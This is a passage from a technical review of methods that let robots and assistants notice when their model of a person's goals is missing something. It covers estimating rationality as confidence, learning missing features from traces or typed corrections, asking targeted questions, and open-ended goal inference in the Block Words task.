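ln [P(best rule) ÷ (1 − P(best rule))] > 16

A value of 16 natural units corresponds to odds of about 8.9 million to 1. In one example, the agent reached the threshold on the 18th trial. Until then, it had no preference for correct answers and guessed as often as it could, because wrong answers were informative too. After committing, it avoided wrong answers completely.

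The paper reports 64 games with different random starting conditions:

| Information gain included | Mean trials to find the rule | Mean score (correct minus incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| States, parameters and models | 19.4 | 150 |
| States only | 28.5 | 89.2 |
| None | not reported; about half the games failed within 64 trials | 51 |

The middle row leaves out two terms at once, so it doesn't show how much the information gain about models contributes on its own. The only evidence for that is one example run, in which the agent without this term still couldn't decide between two rules after 32 trials. The paper suggests that information gain about parameters is enough to eliminate many implausible rules, and that the term for models matters most once a few good candidates remain.

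In one of the 64 games, the agent committed to a wrong rule after only six trials. Such an error would almost never happen in so few games if the odds of 8.9 million to 1 were accurate, so the agent was overconfident in at least some cases, even though the true rule was on its list. A commitment can also be hard to reverse. The paper suggests multiplying the counts of the chosen rule by a large number, such as 512, to stop the agent from exploring. The agent would then need about 512 contrary results for one combination of balls and answer before it considered the two responses equally likely there. The paper also describes a version that keeps the counts low, which makes the agent easier to correct.

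The agent also depends on the researchers for its candidate rules. There are 432 combinations of balls, gaze and answer, and if each could be right or wrong, there would be 2⁴³² possible rules. The researchers reduced these to 81 by assuming that the colour of one ball always determines which ball to match. Any of three balls could play this role, and there are 27 ways to assign a ball to match to each colour. The paper calls the choice of alternative models "an outstanding issue" and says that its assumptions don't provide a universal way to choose them. For example, the 81 candidates don't include a rule under which answers count only while the agent is looking at its starting point.

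### A person's behaviour as data

None of these papers applies its method to inferring a person's goals. The digits are the only data that people produced, and the model learned how people write them, not what the writers were trying to achieve. Any claim about how the methods would work in the kitchen is therefore an extrapolation.

Supervised structure learning would probably have trouble with the order in which a person shows their goals. Suppose the person makes tea and coffee in the kitchen and then makes tea in another room, so the model adds a factor for the room. If the person then feeds the cat for the first time, the program no longer considers adding that goal as a new state of the factor that holds tea and coffee. It could add another factor for feeding the cat, but then a goal's place in the model would depend on when the person first showed it. An experimenter can arrange the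 examples to prevent this, but someone going about their day won't show every goal in one room before moving to the next.

Adding factors is still a promising way to handle missing features. If the household robot carrying the cup had a camera, a model that can discover vertical position from pixels might find the cup's height above the table. The robot would also have to learn that the person cares about the height, because a factor that predicts what the camera sees doesn't include anyone's preferences.

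AXIOM's threshold would depend heavily on what counts as one observation. Handling cat food has a probability of 0.10 under tea and 0.25 under an empty component that gives all four actions equal probability. If α is above 0.4, the first such action opens a new component, and so does any other action that is equally unusual for someone making tea. If α is below 0.4, the action counts as tea, which makes handling cat food more probable under tea. Each later action is then even less likely to open a component, so the five actions never produce a new goal. If the assistant instead treats all five as a single observation, a new component opens whenever α is above about 0.01.

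Merging has a different weakness, because AXIOM judges merges partly by the agent's own reward. An assistant could merge a person's goals of feeding the cat and eating breakfast if it earned the same reward for fetching a bowl in both cases and the movements that followed looked alike.

The assistant's preferences could also affect how plausible it finds a model. Friston and colleagues note that expected free energy gives a model a higher prior if it accounts for outcomes the agent prefers. This made no difference in the digit test, which had no preferred outcomes. But a designer would normally make an assistant prefer that people accept its help. The prior would then favour models in which people accept help, and the assistant would need stronger evidence to conclude that someone wants something else.

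Choosing informative actions, such as holding out a mug and a bowl to see which one the person takes, could help an assistant that already has the right goal among its candidates. But if the only candidates are tea and coffee, each cat-feeding action still doubles the odds in favour of tea, and the log odds pass 16 after 24 actions. A higher threshold would only delay the mistake. The agent in the three-ball task also had no preference against wrong guesses until it had found the rule, so it could experiment freely. A person may stop using an assistant that repeatedly hands them the wrong thing while it experiments.

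## A robot arm that notices it cannot explain a correction

A robot can keep its list of goals fixed and still estimate how well those goals explain what a person does. Bobu and colleagues built this check into a seven-joint robot arm and tested it with people who moved the arm by hand. The arm carries a cup to a table. A person either guides it through the whole path, which is a demonstration, or pushes it while it is working, which is a correction. The robot's model includes only some of the features the person may care about. The experimenters choose which ones, so they can compare how the robot interprets a person when the model includes a feature and when it doesn't.

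*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), an earlier conference paper, covered only corrections. The 2020 article added demonstrations and described the method more generally.

### Estimating β along with the goal

In the demonstration experiments, the robot knows three features of a path: how fast the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table, and how close it comes to a laptop. A goal θ is a list of three weights on these features, and θ · Φ(x) is the cost of path x, so lower is better. The probability of a path follows the Boltzmann rule, with cost in place of value:

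P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β × θ · Φ(x)) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × θ · Φ(x′)) over all paths x′

Nobody can sum over every possible path, so Bobu and colleagues use a sample of 1,500.

Instead of using a fixed β, the robot treats it as a second unknown and updates a joint belief about θ and β after each demonstration:

new belief(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × old belief(θ, β)

The robot considers 19 values of θ and nine of β, from 0.01 to 100. If the person's path scores much better than the alternatives under some θ, a high β makes that path more probable, and the robot's belief shifts towards that θ and a high β. If the path scores no better than the alternatives, a high β makes it less probable, and the belief shifts towards a low β for that θ. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's "situational confidence" and interpret it as a measure of how well the robot's model explains this person in this situation,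 rather than how rational the person is.

This reading works only if every θ has the same length. Scaling up the weights has the same effect as scaling up β, so the robot could otherwise describe the same badly explained path with a low β and ordinary weights or with a high β and tiny weights. Bobu and colleagues therefore allow only lists whose squared weights add up to one.

The robot raises a flag when:

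for every θ, the most probable β given that θ < ε

where ε is a threshold the designer chooses. Unlike a normalised posterior, this rule doesn't compare the goals with each other, so a goal can't pass merely by fitting less badly than the rest. The threshold has no natural value, and Bobu and colleagues suggest setting it with a few simulated paths.

### Three demonstrations

Three examples show how the joint belief responds. In the first, a planning program computed the best path for keeping the cup close to the table. The robot put the most probability on the highest available β and the correct θ, which places all the weight on distance to the table.

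In the second, a real person guided the arm with the same aim. The robot still favoured the correct θ, but because the person's path was less exact, it did so with a lower β and its belief was more spread out.

In the third demonstration, the program computed a perfect path for keeping the cup away from the person's body, a feature the robot didn't have. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all 19 goals and settled on the lowest values of β. The path contained no human error, so the low β came from the missing feature.

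### Stopping, ignoring or discounting

Bobu and colleagues describe three ways to use a low β. If the person and the robot are working on something together, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. If the robot is doing its own task and the person only occasionally pushes it, the robot can ignore a push it can't explain. Or it can use every input but give poorly explained ones less influence, by choosing the plan with the lowest expected cost under its joint belief. A variant multiplies each goal's cost by β, so the plan prioritizes what the robot is most confident about.

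Ignoring the input is the riskiest of these options when a goal is missing from the robot's model, because the robot discards the pushes that could reveal the goal. If a person pushed the arm away from their face, it would return to its old path. Stopping to ask at least gives the person a chance to explain.

In the kitchen example, discounting keeps the assistant from becoming confident in the wrong goal. Suppose the assistant knows only tea and coffee, and gives equal prior probability to two values of β, 0 and 1. After five cat-feeding actions, β = 0 has a posterior of 99.5%. The posterior for tea is 50.2%, compared with 97% when β was fixed at 1, and it doesn't rise above 54% at any point.

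At β = 0 each action has a probability of 0.25, the same as under a flat spare slot. But an assistant with a spare slot can update it using the episode. An assistant that only lowers β has nowhere to store what it observed, so it is no better prepared the next time the person feeds the cat.

Discounting also returns the assistant to its prior, which may favour the wrong action. If the prior for tea is 80% because this person usually makes tea, the probability of tea will still be about 80% after the five actions. An assistant that acts on its best guess will then switch on the kettle, although it has almost no confidence that tea explains what the person is doing.

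### Twelve people guiding the arm

For the first case study, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people to guide the arm from a shelf to the table, past a laptop, and told each one what to prioritise. They then calculated the robot's belief after one demonstration and after all 12.

| What people aimed for | Did the robot have the feature? | Single demonstrations | All twelve together |
|---|---|---|---|
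| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the right goal for 10 of 12 | Right goal, β about 1 |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every goal in the example shown | Low β, with more certainty |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Some gave a high β to avoiding the laptop, others a low β to every goal | Low β, slightly higher for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal in the example shown | Right goal, fairly high β |

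The first two rows show the results the method should produce. In the laptop task, the most probable β was 100 for a good single demonstration but about 1 for the whole group, because two people brought the cup too close to the laptop. The robot still identified the right goal.

The third row shows how a missing feature can go undetected. From the new starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. If it later carried a cup through a room with no laptop, it would have no reason to keep the cup away from people.

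The fourth row shows the opposite error. The robot adds up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal path drops straight to the table and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is natural but looks careless by the robot's measure. A person can therefore get a poor fit for a goal already in the robot's model, because the designer's formula for that goal differs from the person's idea of it.

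Pooling the demonstrations helped in both cases, but they came from twelve people with the same instructions. A household robot may have only one person to learn from, and that person might not want to demonstrate the same thing a dozen times.

### Reading a single push

Corrections need a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while it is still moving. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was. The robot works out how the push would change the features it knows about, then finds the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount:

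β̂ = k ÷ [2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ measures how much the person minds the effort. If someone wants the cup closer to the table and pushes straight down, u and u* are almost the same and β̂ is high. If they push the arm sideways, away from their body, the cup may also sink a little, but a much gentler downward push would have lowered it just as much.

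Suppose two people each push with a strength of 10, and the gentlest equivalent push has a strength of 9.9 for the first person and 3 for the second. The first push then has a β̂ about 46 times as high as the second.

To interpret these numbers, Bobu and colleagues recruited another 12 people and told each of them whether to correct the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. They then recalculated β̂ as if the robot had known different sets of features. On average, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), but judging by the F ratio, this accounted for only about 2% of the variation in β̂. Pushes aimed at missing features produced values close to zero, while pushes aimed at known features produced widely varying values because some people pushed more efficiently than others. A single low value is therefore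 weak evidence that the robot lacks a feature.

The researchers used this data to turn β̂ into a probability that a known feature explains the push. The robot then adjusts its weights:

new θ = old θ − step size × w × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

where w is close to 1 if a known feature probably explains the push and close to 0 if it probably doesn't. The standard method always uses w = 1. When someone pushes the arm away from their body and the cup happens to sink, the standard method learns that they want the cup lower.

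### Testing the method during a task

In the main user study, 12 people from a university campus corrected the arm while it learned. They were six women and six men, aged 18 to 30. Ten had a technical background, and none had used this robot before. In the study's two-by-two design, the robot either estimated β or used the standard method, and it either had or lacked the feature the person was correcting.

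The arm took a cup from the participant and put it on the table. In two of the four tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held it at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot had no feature for the error. Participants first saw the faulty path and the path they should teach. After a practice round, they completed two recorded rounds with each method, without knowing how either worked.

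The researchers measured regret, which is how far the features of the robot's final path were from those of the desired path. They also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning. A large total suggests that the robot kept learning things and then unlearning them.

| Measure | Overall effect of estimating β | Interaction with whether the feature was known | Feature known | Feature missing |
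|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | F(1,187) = 7.8, p = 0.0058 | F(1,187) = 6.77, p = 0.0101 | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled | F(1,187) = 76.43, p < 0.0001 | F(1,187) = 33.3, p < 0.0001 | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

When the robot had the relevant feature, estimating β made no significant difference, so the extra caution didn't noticeably hold back ordinary learning. When the feature was missing, estimating β reduced both regret and the distance the weights travelled, and the main benefit was steadier learning. The article gives no standardised effect sizes, but its F ratios imply that the choice of method accounted for about 4% of the variation in regret and 29% of the variation in the weights' travel, leaving aside variation due to the other factors.

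Participants also answered questions on a seven-point scale. They reported fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β (F(1,7) = 9.15, p = 0.0046). With those degrees of freedom, that F ratio would give a p-value of about 0.02, which is still below the usual threshold. There was no significant difference in whether they thought the robot had completed the task (p = 0.348) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46).

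Those answers are consistent with what the method can do. When a feature was missing, the robot couldn't learn what was wrong with the path under either method, and estimating β only kept it from spoiling the parts that were already right. The 2018 paper reports the same regret and survey statistics, so the two publications describe one user study and don't count as separate confirmations.

The participants were real people, but the researchers assigned their goals so that they could measure regret against a known answer. They also calibrated the robot with pushes that corrected the cup's height and angle, the same two features it had to handle in the study, so the results don't show how well it would recognise a correction that nobody had anticipated. The study tested only discounting and didn't include a robot that stopped to ask, so it doesn't show how often a robot would raise the flag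 without good reason.

### When some goal fits every single input

Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their method is that a robot may explain an input fairly well even when the person's real goal is missing from its set of goals. The robot then treats the mismatch as slight noise. The problem gets worse as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a goal that fits any one input. The only solution they see is to collect more inputs, and more varied ones, until no single goal fits them all, even if each input fits some goal.

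Suppose the kitchen assistant now knows four goals, one for each kind of action. At β = 1, each goal gives its own action a probability of 0.70 and the other three 0.10 each. The person's real goal isn't on the list and involves all four actions, one after another. After the first action, one goal fits perfectly, and its most probable β is the highest the assistant allows. After two different actions, the most probable β for the best-fitting goal is about 0.56. It falls to 0.21 after three and 0 after four. An assistant that raises a flag when this value drops below 0.1 would do so only after the fourth action, when the person may be nearly finished.

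If the person had repeated the first action instead, β would have stayed high, so the robot needs to see a variety of actions as well as a large number of them. It could prevent that variety by stepping in after the first action to help with the wrong goal.

A low β can also come from a mistaken assumption about how people choose their actions, and the method can't distinguish this from a missing goal.

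### From pedestrians to shared control

The idea of treating β as confidence in a model came from work on drones that fly near people. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used it in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* to predict where a pedestrian would walk. If β is high, the drone predicts that the person will head straight for a known destination. If β is low, its prediction spreads out in all directions and it leaves more room. Older observations gradually lose their influence, so β can rise again when the person goes back to behaving predictably.

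Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared a version of the drone that estimated β with versions that fixed it at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known destination, all three versions performed about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the drone's model, the version that estimated β stayed farther from them and arrived sooner.

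In a third set of walks, people visited two known destinations and then headed for an unknown one. Estimating β made the drone several seconds faster, but it came about as close to the person as with either fixed value. This result does not support the paper's conclusion that the method was also safer with unknown goals.

A low β is more useful to a drone than to an assistant. The drone only has to avoid the person, so it can respond well without knowing where they are going, but an arm carrying someone's cup needs to know where they want it put.

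Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, applied the idea to an arm that a person steers while the robot helps. Two members of the team had also worked on the 2020 article. The robot estimates a separate β̂ for each task it knows and uses the value for the most probable task to divide control:

person's share of control = the smaller of 1 and 1/β̂

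The person has full control when β̂ is 1 or less, and a quarter of it when β̂ is 4. In one test, the researchers steered the arm perfectly towards a goal that wasn't on its list. The normalised probability of one of the two listed goals quickly rose to 1, just as tea's did in the kitchen. A robot that used that probability to divide control would have taken over completely. But β̂ stayed low enough for both listed goals that the person stayed in charge.

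Eleven people then used a keyboard to steer a simulated version of the arm. When the task was missing from the robot's list, they made smaller errors (p = 0.005) and needed less effort (p = 0.0005) with the detection method than with a standard method that assumes β = 1. They did about as well as with no assistance, which is the most that detection alone can offer. The robot became more helpful only after it learned the missing task from five demonstrations.

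Pedestrian prediction still uses the same joint inference. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) run it 125 times a second on a graphics processor and can track several people at once. In their grocery store example, the robot considers three values of β and a fixed list of places where the shopper might be going. The calculation is much faster than before, but it doesn't add destinations to the list.

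*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods for inferring rewards still require the designer to choose β, and leaves estimating it to future work. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does vary β, but to give less weight to people's comparisons of an AI model's outputs when those comparisons are probably biased.

Other recent work in robotics has replaced the single β with one for each feature, which helps because a single low value doesn't show which part of the model is at fault. But *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) interprets a feature's β as how much the person attended to that feature, so a low value points to a feature the robot already represents but the person demonstrated poorly. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same kind of diagnosis to choose what to ask. If nobody has included the distance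 to the person's body among the features, there is no β for it.

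## Robots that learn a missing feature or ask about it

When a robot can't explain a person's push, it needs to find out which feature it is missing. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) use β̂, the confidence estimate from the earlier arm experiments, to decide when the robot should ask. If β̂ falls below the threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature before updating its weights.

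Several systems from 2026 also use help from the person. Two of them ask about features the robot already has but whose weights it is uncertain about, which is a different problem from a missing feature. Another writes new features from a person's typed complaint.

### Feature traces

The robot could ask for more demonstrations of the whole task and train a neural network on them, but a single demonstration has many explanations. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may also have kept the cup upright, or may simply like curved paths. The robot could instead ask the person for a number at each position, such as how close to the laptop the cup feels, but it would need a great many numbers, and people are unreliable at giving them.

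A feature trace is a sequence of positions along which the missing feature only decreases. To teach the robot about a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop, then moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this from several heights and in several directions, because identical traces would teach the robot nothing new.

The end of the trace matters as much as the direction, because the person marks where the feature should reach zero by stopping at a distance they find comfortable. The feature therefore includes their own idea of "far enough." In the earlier study, the designer's formula for closeness to the table made people who lowered the cup gradually look careless. A feature taught by traces is less likely to have this fault, provided the person moves the arm as they meant to.

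### Fitting a function to the traces

A small neural network φ takes the robot's raw state, meaning the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, and returns a value between 0 and 1. For any two states s and s′ on a trace, the model gives the probability that s has more of the feature:

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) ÷ [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

This is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two options, with feature values in place of rewards. Training adjusts the network to make the order of the states on every trace as probable as possible. Because the rule treats that order as probable rather than certain, a trace with a small movement in the wrong direction is still usable.

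Every pair of states on a trace gives a comparison, so a trace of 39 states, the average length of the expert's traces, gives 741 comparisons. These comparisons only order the states within each trace, so the training data also treat the starting points of all traces as equal, and likewise the end points. Without these ties, the network could give one trace values from 0.9 to 0.6 and another values from 0.4 to 0.1. For features where a trace can't easily run from one extreme to the other, the person can rate the trace's ends from 0 to 10.

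Like the networks of Bighashdel and colleagues, this one can't learn about anything its inputs leave out. But when Bobu and colleagues gave it both positions and orientations, it learned coincidental correlations between them, so in the main experiments they trained it on only one or the other. They also tried a rule that chose between the two automatically and was right about 85% of the time.

### Rereading the push

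The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then returns to the push that it couldn't explain and updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which after a lesson is the new one. The standard method changes this weight in proportion to how much the push changed the feature. Suppose the new laptop feature totals 6 along the planned path and 2 along the pushed path. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.4. The robot plans paths that keep the weighted total of its features low, so its new path stays farther from the laptop.

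Lindley advised adding the new hypothesis and recalculating from the old evidence. The robot does this only for the push that triggered the lesson. If an earlier push was also about the laptop but the robot took it to be about the table, the mistaken weight remains until someone corrects it.

### Expert and novice teachers

Bobu and colleagues first had an expert teach six features to a real robot arm. They checked each learned feature at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. With ten traces, most learned features closely resembled the intended ones. The hardest, which discouraged the arm from passing between two objects, was only roughly right.

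They then compared the method with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations of the whole task. Each of three tasks left out one feature. In one task this was the distance to the person, the same kind of feature that had misled the robot in the earlier demonstration study. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), even though the demonstrations contained more states. The advantage was much smaller for the paths the robot planned from those rewards (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). The F ratios suggest that, with the other factors set aside, the choice of method accounted for about 36% of the variation in reward error but only 2% of the variation in path quality.

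The user study took place online because of the pandemic. Twelve people, eleven of them men and all with a technical background, dragged a simulated arm with a cursor. After practising with ten traces for one feature, each person gave ten for each of three others: closeness to the table, distance to the laptop and distance to a person. The features they taught were far more accurate than untrained ones (p < 0.0001) and somewhat less accurate than the expert's, though not significantly (p = 0.096). When the robot learned rewards with the novices' features, it still did better than the network trained on an expert's demonstrations (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001).

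The study tested whether people could teach a feature, but not the full sequence in which a person pushes the robot and then teaches it the missing feature. The participants never corrected a robot. The researchers told them which features to teach, and an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as someone would have to after pushing the arm away without thinking about why.

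*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. The person teaches each feature separately and then demonstrates the task. This usually worked better than learning everything from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

### Features that vary too much

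In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot already has a list of features and looks for any that the person neglected while demonstrating. A person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may carry it 10 centimetres from a laptop in one demonstration and 40 in the next. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to show that they do.

The test statistic is the sample variance of each feature across n demonstrations:

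variance of feature i = sum of (value in each demonstration − mean value)² ÷ (n − 1)

A feature's variance alone doesn't show whether the demonstrator attended to it, because some features naturally vary more than others. The researchers therefore simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible subset of the features, and recorded how much each feature varied with and without attention. Suppose the typical variance of the laptop distance is 1 with attention and 4 without, and the variances follow scaled chi-squared distributions, as they approximately did in the simulations. A variance of 3 across ten demonstrations is then about 49 times as likely if the demonstrator neglected the distance as if they attended to it. A variance of 2 is only 1.7 times as likely. The robot multiplies these likelihoods over all features, combines them with a prior, and picks the most probable set of neglected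 features. With four features, it compares 16 sets.

Features irrelevant to the task also vary widely, so a language model first removes them. It is prompted to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop it when in doubt. In one test, it dropped the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. That is sensible for most people, but someone with a severe apple allergy might want their cup kept well away from the apple, and the filter would have removed the feature the robot needs to represent that preference.

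The robot then states which feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When the robot combines the new demonstrations with the original ones, it gives the named feature a high β in the new set and a low β in the original set, and does the reverse for the other features. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features.

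Twelve people tried it with a real robot arm carrying a mug. They knew the four objectives in advance: the arm should carry the mug upright and low over the table, without coming near the laptop or a person. For each of two neglected features, they gave three further demonstrations under each of three conditions: the robot asked for them without guidance, showed the path it would take before asking, or named the neglected feature.

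| Request | Change in normalised reward | Workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot showed its path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the request that named the feature improved the reward (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), and the improvement was about 2% of the range between the worst and best paths. It also depended on the adjusted values of β, without which the demonstrations that followed a named feature lowered the reward by 0.017. When all three conditions used the same adjustment, the differences between them were no longer significant. The researchers argue that the adjustment is justified only when the robot has told people what to attend to. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

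Naming a feature also left some people unsure what to show. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some kept the arm as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before. The robot always named the right feature, so the experiment didn't test whether it could detect neglected features from real people's demonstrations.

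### Choosing between two paths

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, the robot shows a person two paths and asks which one they prefer, rather than asking for more demonstrations from someone who has already struggled to give them. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features, discards what they implied about neglected ones, and starts with weights near zero for features that a language model labeled irrelevant. It then picks the pair of paths from which it expects to learn the most about the weights. Since it is most uncertain about the neglected features, most of its questions concern those.

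In simulations of an arm carrying a utensil near a stove or a cup near a laptop, the robot's average reward was 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten than with the standard method, which keeps everything the demonstrations implied. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in a case with two neglected features.

The user study tested two priors, each with and without the robot naming the neglected feature before its questions. Twelve people each answered ten questions for each of two features in all four conditions, or 80 questions per person. The new prior improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 126.7, p < 0.001), and so did naming the feature (F(1,11) = 71.9, p < 0.001). Together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Naming the feature also reduced workload from about 25 to 17 on the 100-point scale.

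These effects are much clearer than those in the demonstration study, but the participants' situation was easier. A simulated demonstrator supplied the imperfect demonstrations, and the researchers told the robot which features it had neglected. The participants again received their objectives in advance. Like the demonstration system, this one assumes a list of candidate features, and a person's answers can't add to it.

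### Features from a typed complaint

Language models can also provide candidate features. Some systems use them only to choose among existing inputs. *Masked IRL* (2025), for instance, uses a language model to mark which parts of the robot's state matter for an instruction and to clarify ambiguous wording. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which also adds new features.

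The person watches the robot's planned path and types a correction, such as a warning not to spill coffee on the laptop. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, checks whether the current features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code to calculate it. It then tries to infer the intention behind the correction and may broaden the feature, for example from distance to the laptop to distance to any electronic device. Finally, it removes features it classifies as irrelevant. The robot learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

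FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on seven simulated navigation problems, where 1 means the best possible path. A method that could only add features did as well when nothing else was needed, but scored 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. When the language model rewrote the whole list of features in one step, scores varied widely, from 0.64 to 0.99.

In one study, 12 people each typed five successive corrections for each of three methods. They rated FLEX above the add-only method for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). When the researchers later combined these corrections with an expert's demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. So real people's words can produce a usable feature that the robot lacked. But the researchers chose the preferences and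 showed participants the ideal path beside the robot's, so participants were describing a visible difference rather than a wish of their own.

The system relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. These are also the preferences a designer is most likely to have left out. The broadening step may also guess wrong. Someone may want the cup kept away from one laptop because it holds an unsaved thesis, but not mind about the old phone next to it. Removing features is also risky, because a person who complains about the laptop may still care about other things.

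### The cost of asking

| System | What the person gives | Amount in the user study | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues | Feature traces | 10 per feature | The feature to teach |
| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | Demonstrations | 3 per feature and condition | The objectives and the neglected feature |
| *Asking Smarter Questions* | Choices between two paths | 10 per feature and condition | The objectives and the neglected feature |
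| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | Typed corrections | 5 per method | The preference and an ideal path |

Choosing between paths takes less physical effort than guiding a robot arm. *Asking Smarter Questions* compared the condition in which the robot named a feature across the choice and demonstration studies. Physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for choices and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload was also lower for choices, but not significantly, and the comparison involved two separate groups of people.

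The burden also depends on how often the robot asks unnecessarily. If 5% of a person's pushes concern a missing feature, and the robot asks for a new feature after 80% of those pushes and 10% of the others, about 70% of its requests would be false alarms. In each false alarm, the person would be asked to give ten traces of a feature that the robot already has. Bobu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. A person who gets several such requests may stop correcting the robot, which would then lose the evidence it needs to detect a feature that is missing.

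False alarms can also damage what the robot has learned. When the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded a correct weight and performed worse until enough answers had replaced it. Even a correct diagnosis can narrow the questions too much. In simulations with one neglected feature, naming it made the robot improve quickly and then get worse, because the answers concerned only that feature and didn't show how to balance it against the others. Some participants noticed the same problem, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

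All these methods need input that the person may be unable to give. To trace a feature, they must know where it is strongest and where it disappears, which Bobu and colleagues concede is difficult for something as abstract as comfort. To type a correction, they must be able to put it into words. People can also misjudge what a robot has missed. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, participants who watched the robot's planned path often misidentified the neglected feature, even though they had heard all four objectives beforehand.

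Someone who finds a robot arm unsettling may not know whether the cause is its speed, its height or its approach from behind, but they could still say which of two paths bothers them less. If speed isn't among the candidate features, though, the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* would calculate that it could learn nothing from comparing a slow path with an otherwise identical fast one, so it would have no reason to show them that pair.

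## Guessing goals from an open-ended set: the Block Words experiment

Robots that ask for a missing feature depend on the person to supply it, but people often work out each other's goals just by watching. Someone who sees a friend walk to the kitchen might guess that she wants a snack or some tea, without being given a list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models how people might do this and compares the model with the guesses of 100 participants.

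In their task, Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks into towers that read from top to bottom, and an observer guesses which word the agent is spelling. Earlier versions gave the observer a list of possible words, such as the five in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues told participants only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the scenario, the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words.

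Studies still rarely collect open-ended answers from people. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), another study of block building, asked its 60 participants to choose between two possible goals.

### Making up candidates while watching

The model uses open-ended sequential inverse plan search, which extends a method for fixed lists of goals from Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues' *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Both methods treat the agent as a planner that looks only a limited distance ahead. For each candidate word, the algorithm simulates this planner and estimates how many moves the agent would still need after each possible action. The Boltzmann rule, with β = 1 and the negative of this estimate in place of value, then gives the probability of each action.

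Simulating plans for hundreds of words is slow, so the algorithm keeps at most N words, with N between 2 and 50 in the experiments. After every action, it proposes N new ones. The proposer is a model of letter sequences that completes the tower the agent has just stacked. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the proposer checks whether the agent moved a block to reach one underneath, and tries to form a word with the lower block. If that fails too, it picks an existing tower at random, favouring those that look like parts of words.

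The algorithm then gives each new word a weight:

weight = P(word) × P(all actions so far | word) ÷ P(proposing the word)

The first two factors are the usual prior and likelihood. As in Lindley's procedure, the likelihood covers every action from the beginning, so a candidate added late is also scored on the actions that came before it.

The divisor corrects for the proposer producing some words more often than others. Suppose two words have the same prior and explain the actions equally well, but the proposer produces one of them 50% of the time and the other 5%. The second word gets ten times the weight each time it is proposed, which on average makes up for it being proposed a tenth as often.

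The algorithm multiplies the weight of each word it already had by the probability of the latest action. Finally, it draws N words from the whole collection, favouring those with high weights, and merges duplicates.

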